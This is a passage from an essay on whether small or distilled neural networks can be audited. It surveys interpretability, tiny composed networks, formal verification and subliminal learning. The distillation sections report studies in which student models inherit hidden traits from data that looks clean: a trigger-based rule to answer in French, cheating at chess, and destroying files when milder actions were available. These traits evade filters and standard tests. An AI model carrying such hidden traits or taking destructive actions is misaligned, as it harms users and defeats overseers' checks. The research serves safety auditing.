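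Single weights in dense models rarely passed, but a dense model may be readable in some other set of pieces. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the main weight matrices of a dense model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They trained the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary at each position in the text, and so that any combination of the unnecessary ones can be switched off without changing the output much. About 10,000 pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 necessary at each position. Many of them respond to recognisable kinds of input, and the researchers could manually rewrite a part of the model that predicts emotions.

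However, the pieces don't account for everything the model does. When only the ones marked as necessary were active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Explaining all 205 pieces behind an answer would therefore explain a noticeably weaker model than the one that gave it. The researchers also searched for the most damaging ways to switch off supposedly unnecessary pieces. The output was still fairly close to the original after a short search, but nothing like it after a longer one. They argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such search.

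### Are neurons readable after all?

Researchers had looked for new pieces because the obvious ones, neurons, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Many train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the neurons' activity as cleaner features. Several results in 2026 suggested that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

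In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that many neurons that seem to have several meanings began with one and gained related ones. One of the best-known neurons that seemed to mix unrelated meanings is in an early image model, and responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shaped contours, because it also responds to foxes and pointed flames. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

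According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this audit preliminary. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable.

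Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still seemed to mix meanings. He also doubts that readable neurons can guarantee a complete understanding. The Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fired together with a neuron for socks.

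### Which standard does a leaf need?

ARC can't explain a network with 432 parameters, while Cammarata can read most of the neurons in one with 32 billion. Both can be right because they use different standards. A person can describe in a sentence what each of five of the smaller network's 16 hidden neurons does, so by the looser standard it is already partly readable. ARC still can't deduce from those descriptions how often the network is right, because they are approximate and leave out most of the other neurons. This problem is far greater in a large model. If 70% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, about 92,000 don't, and even those that do may do other things in the cases that matter.

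An auditable leaf needs the stricter kind of understanding, at least on its permitted inputs. Readable parts can expose a particular fault, as they did with the bracket counter, but they can't establish that there are no others. An accuracy figure isn't enough by itself either, because it is an average. ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network is useful because it also shows where the errors are: they occur only when the two numbers agree to within about one part in 2,048. A builder could use ordinary code to reject any pair that agrees to within one part in a thousand, and the network would be right about every remaining pair.

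Limiting the inputs can matter more than shrinking the network. If a leaf has only 200 possible prompts and always answers each one the same way, checking all 200 covers its whole behaviour, whatever the network's size. Checking every input is impossible if the leaf has to read passages that nobody has seen in advance, and a network that can read passages has far more than 432 parameters.

Where researchers have fully understood a trained network, they no longer need it. ARC's hand-built versions were more accurate than the originals, and a programmer who understands the quotation circuit can replace it with a line of code that repeats the opening mark. Builders use networks as leaves mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to write as explicit code, such as judging whether a paragraph is relevant. No network that does such a task has met the stricter standard.

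## Do small specialised or distilled models make auditable leaves?

A network that judges whether a paragraph is relevant will be too large to explain in full, but it can be far smaller than a frontier model. Builders usually train a small model for such a job by specialisation or distillation. Specialisation means training a model further on examples of a single subtask, such as naming the state in which a passage places a mountain. Distillation means training a small model, the student, to copy a larger one, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next token. Builders often combine the two methods by having a large model write the examples for a small specialist.

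A small specialised model used as a leaf has less unrelated knowledge to draw on, so it is less likely to answer from memory or to work out the whole question instead of just its own step. The builder knows which inputs it is meant for and can write code to reject any others. It also takes so little compute to run that someone may be able to test it on every permitted input.

These attractions depend on how small the model is and what it has to read. Code could limit a frontier model's inputs in the same way. Specialising a language model by training it further on, say, passages about mountains changes how it handles such passages, but most of what it learned earlier is still in its parameters.

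### Small enough for a laptop

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) argues that small models should do most of the work in agent systems. It defines a small language model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than ten billion parameters met this definition.

They argue that agents use only a narrow part of what a large model can do, and that small models are already good enough for that part. Running a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. A model trained on one output format is also less likely to break the surrounding code by replying in another. To convert an existing system, a builder would record its model calls, remove private data, group similar calls, and train a small model on 10,000 to 100,000 examples from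 each group. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) similarly makes small models the default and keeps large ones for difficult cases, such as safety-critical judgements.

This argument is that small models cost less and work well enough, not that people can understand them. The smallest models that Belcak and colleagues give as examples have about 125 million parameters, which would take four years to read at one per second. That is about 290,000 times as many parameters as in the 432-parameter network that ARC couldn't explain.

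Whether a small model is adequate also depends on how well the system splits the task. Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that larger models understand language better by arguing that the subtasks will be too simple for this to matter. But the small solver in Cao and colleagues' experiment was too weak for many of its subquestions, and training moved its work into the larger decomposer. A leaf that is too weak for its subtask can therefore make a system harder to follow.

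### Composing very small networks

In 2024, two researchers proposed building AI systems from much smaller parts. Language models would write the systems as readable code, with shallow networks for the small jobs that code does badly, and people would review each change. As a precedent, the researchers pointed to Stockfish, a chess program that was superhuman before it used any deep learning. It had gained more than 700 points of playing strength while its code stayed about the same length.

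They tried the idea on photographs of one kind of flower. One tiny network learned to detect petals, another learned to detect the disc in the middle, and a third used these two to detect flower heads. The combined recogniser was right 76% of the time. Half the test pictures showed the flower, so guessing would have scored 50%. A single small network trained on the whole task scored 92%, which is a third of the error rate. The method also relied on a large network, Segment Anything, to cut the pictures into parts.

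The sizes in this comparison are a little uncertain. The researchers originally measured the composed networks in neurons and the single network in parameters, and a reader asked whether this was a typo. A network with 1,000 neurons usually has far more than 1,000 parameters. The proposal now limits each network to 1,000 parameters, but still mentions 1,000 neurons elsewhere.

Splitting a task among tiny networks worked much better in a study of arithmetic. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) used a transformer with 11,856 parameters. The task was to take four digits and give the last digit of *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*. For 7, 5, 3 and 4, the sum is 35 + 12 = 47, so the answer is 7. One specialist learned to give the last digit of a product, and another the last digit of a sum. The first turns 7 × 5 into 5 and 3 × 4 into 2, and the second adds these to get 7.

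Each approach had 160 training examples in total. Ootani trained each version ten times from different random seeds and counted a run as successful if it solved at least 70% of a separate set of problems.

| Approach | Successful runs | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One network, trained on final answers | 0 of 10 | 21 |
| One network, also trained to write the intermediate results | 0 of 10 | 31 |
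| Two specialists with 80 examples each | 10 of 10 | 89 |

These figures come from the better of two settings for weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small during training. At the other setting, the specialists succeeded in four of ten runs and the single networks succeeded in none.

The specialists did better because their examples covered more of what they had to learn. Each specialist's 80 examples cover 80% of its 100 possible inputs, while 160 examples cover only 1.6% of the full task's 10,000. Training the single network on the intermediate results didn't make up for this. With 3,000 examples, however, a single network succeeded in all ten runs, so the task can be learned without splitting it, but splitting it reduces the data needed.

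Much of the specialists' success was memorisation. In one run, the pair got 97% of problems right when the last step was a sum from the adding specialist's training data, and 10% when it was a sum left out of that data. In another run, the figures were 98% and 99%, so the adding specialist in that run had learned a general rule. A builder could supply the missing 20 examples and replace each specialist with a table of 100 answers.

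Even at this size, Ootani could list everything the network did but couldn't fully explain how it did it. Researchers have found that some larger networks do this kind of arithmetic by arranging the digits around a circle internally, but this network had no such circle.

Rounding differences could also decide whether training succeeded. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair differed only in the number of processor threads used to train them, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds the results. In 49 pairs, one network succeeded and the other failed. An audit of a network like this therefore applies only to one set of trained parameters, and anyone who repeats the training, even from the same data and starting point, has to repeat the audit.

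### Proving a property of a network

Tiny networks are easier to use when their inputs are a few measurements instead of text, as with networks that detect possible collisions between aircraft or estimate how long a worn part will last. There are too many possible measurements to test them all, but formal verification can sometimes prove that a network behaves properly over a whole range of them.

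A verification problem consists of a network, a range of permitted inputs and a condition that the output must satisfy. A tool then tries to prove the condition or find an input that breaks it. Suppose a leaf compares two readings, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1, using two hidden neurons:

*P* = max(0, *x* − *y*) and *Q* = max(0, *y* − *x*).

Its output is *P* + *Q*, and the builder wants a proof that this never exceeds 1.

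The simplest method is to follow the ranges through the network. Both *x* − *y* and *y* − *x* lie between −1 and 1, so *P* and *Q* each lie between 0 and 1. This only shows that their sum is at most 2, which isn't good enough. The estimate is too high because it ignores that *P* and *Q* can't both be above zero. The tool can fix this by splitting the problem into cases. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, then *Q* is 0, and if *x* is smaller, then *P* is 0. The output is at most 1 in both cases, and together they cover every possible pair of readings.

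The cases soon become too many to check one by one, as with the regions in ARC's networks. Modern tools therefore calculate tighter ranges first and split the problem into cases only where those ranges are inconclusive.

This proof guarantees a limit on the output, but it doesn't explain the network. Although the network computes the distance between the two readings, the condition doesn't involve distance, so a useless network that returned 0.5 for every pair would also satisfy it. Someone who knows that the network computes a distance can predict that readings of 0.2 and 0.9 will give 0.7, and can see why the output never exceeds 1. A proof can describe the behaviour completely only if the builder specifies the correct output exactly, here |*x* − *y*|.

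Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Tools earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong result. The winner was α,β-CROWN, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Numbers it takes in | What a tool has to prove |
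|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated small drone | 275 | 6 | The controller keeps the drone stable within a given region |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | For example, the estimate stays in an expected range for given ranges of input |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | A picture's label stays the same when each pixel changes slightly |
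| Large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | The same, for changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The networks vary widely in size, but each condition for the larger ones covers only a single picture and others that look almost identical to it. The vision transformers are deliberately shallow and narrow because networks of this kind are hard to verify. They label only about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and proving that the label stays the same for near-identical versions of some of those pictures doesn't correct the errors on the other 40%.

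Verification has a more basic limitation for a leaf that reads text, because a proof about a small network doesn't cover whatever turns the text into numbers. One set of problems in the competition involves classifying sentences with a network of only about 4,000 parameters, but that network takes in 30 numbers, so something else has to convert each sentence first.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

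When nobody can check a small model on all its inputs, the source of its training examples matters. A student trained on a teacher's answers will learn some of the teacher's mistakes. It can also learn shortcuts that never produce a mistake in the training data. Suppose the teacher is asked where a passage says a mountain is, but answers from memory instead of using the passage. If every training passage is true, its answers are the same as if it had used the passages, and the student may learn to ignore them too. Including passages with the locations swapped, and checking the teacher's answers to them, would expose this.

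A student model can pick up some of its teacher's traits from training examples that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a student on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and is never told that it loves owls, but after training it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

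Later experiments passed on more worrying traits than a fondness for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. A test set without women's names would not have revealed the rule. Another teacher cheated at chess, and a student trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Useful skills also carried over. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests.

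Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether distillation passes on a trait that would matter in a leaf with tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available, then had it write plans for safe tasks. They discarded every plan that used a destructive tool or a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained students on the rest. In a simulation where the students could act, they permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model. Students of a similar teacher that preferred reversible actions did so in 11.2% of runs.

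Another model, told to flag any hint of deletion in the training data, found one suspicious plan in 1,200, and removing it didn't reduce the transfer. Results varied a lot between training runs. In a simpler test, where students only had to choose an action, they made destructive choices 9%, 38% and 60% of the time in three runs of the same experiment. The students mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade deletion, and they scored about as well as the original model on general tests, so a builder who checked only those two results would have missed the habit.

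### When do traits carry over?

Researchers disagree about how common this is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that a teacher's prompted preference passed to the student in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, the belief that AI is superior to humans, didn't pass at all.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to LoRA, a popular training shortcut. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, traits passed most strongly at middle ranks and not at all when they trained every parameter.

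Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern came from using the same learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) at every rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed on the most of the teacher's preference. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the student's parameters were trained. But with 500,000 lists, training all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly, so the effect doesn't depend on LoRA.

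Nief and colleagues also found that traits often appeared only when the student's prompt began with the same standing instructions as in training. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training. Feng and colleagues kept the instructions the same in training and testing, so their results don't contradict this finding. A builder who tests a distilled leaf with a different prompt template from the one used in the real system could easily miss an inherited trait.

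The usual recipe for training a specialist seems fairly favourable to this kind of transfer. Belcak and colleagues suggest using LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, with tens of thousands of examples. Small add-ons and more examples both strengthened the transfer. But traits pass through number lists much more weakly, if at all, when teacher and student come from different base models. A specialist distilled from another company's frontier model is therefore probably at less risk than one distilled from a modified copy of the same small model.

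The best way to prevent the transfer is unclear. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalised students for departing from the original model's predictions, heavily at first and less as training went on. With number lists, this cut the average rise in the chance of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 points to 0.2. With worked mathematics problems, it only slightly reduced the students' intended gain, from 23.0 points to 22.2. Paraphrasing the prompts in the training data often failed to prevent the transfer.

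Feng and colleagues found that penalties made the transfer stronger, but their main penalties limited changes to the student's parameters, not its predictions. They also reported the learning rate at which each student showed the trait most strongly. Both results could therefore be right, but a builder can't assume that keeping a student close to its original state will stop it from inheriting traits.

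An inherited trait can't affect a leaf's answers unnoticed if someone has checked the leaf on every permitted input. If all 100 answers from the multiplication specialist are right, it doesn't matter what traits its teacher had.

### A checklist for an auditable leaf

The table applies the same questions to three possible leaves. The first is a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. It has 30 end points and uses a few measurements to decide whether a machine part needs inspection. The second is a network with 12,000 parameters that gives the last digit of the product of two digits. The third is a language model with a billion parameters that names the state a mountain is in, according to a passage.

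| Question | Decision tree | 12,000-parameter network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does code keep out every input outside an exactly described set? | Yes, by checking the range of each measurement | Yes, there are 100 pairs of digits | No, a passage can say anything |
| Can someone state what the right output is? | Yes, if engineers have agreed on a rule | Yes, by arithmetic | Only roughly or through examples |
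| Can someone establish the output for every permitted input? | Yes, by reading the 30 paths | Yes, by running all 100 | No, only for a sample |
| Does the same input always give the same output? | Yes | Yes, with fixed parameters and no random choice | Only with suitable settings |
| Can a person explain how it reaches its answers? | Yes | Only partly | No |
| Could an inherited trait escape the checks? | No | No | Yes |
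| Is it auditable? | Yes | Yes, for these 100 inputs | No |

The 12,000-parameter network can be audited without a full explanation because someone can check it on every permitted input. The builder would have to extend that check before allowing any other inputs.

The decision tree is auditable partly because it is small. A person can follow one path through a tree with 100,000 end points, but can't keep the whole tree in mind. The small tree's inputs matter too. If one of its questions were "Does the inspector's report sound worried?", a language model would probably have to answer it, and a person could audit the tree only from that answer onwards.

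The 12,000-parameter network would still be auditable if it took four digits, because a computer can run it on all 10,000 possible inputs in moments. If it took continuous measurements instead, the builder would need a formal proof, and the network would be auditable only if the proof covered everything that matters about its output.

The language model fails because of its inputs. If it only received prompts from a short, fixed list, and its answers to them were consistent and had been checked, it would pass despite its size.
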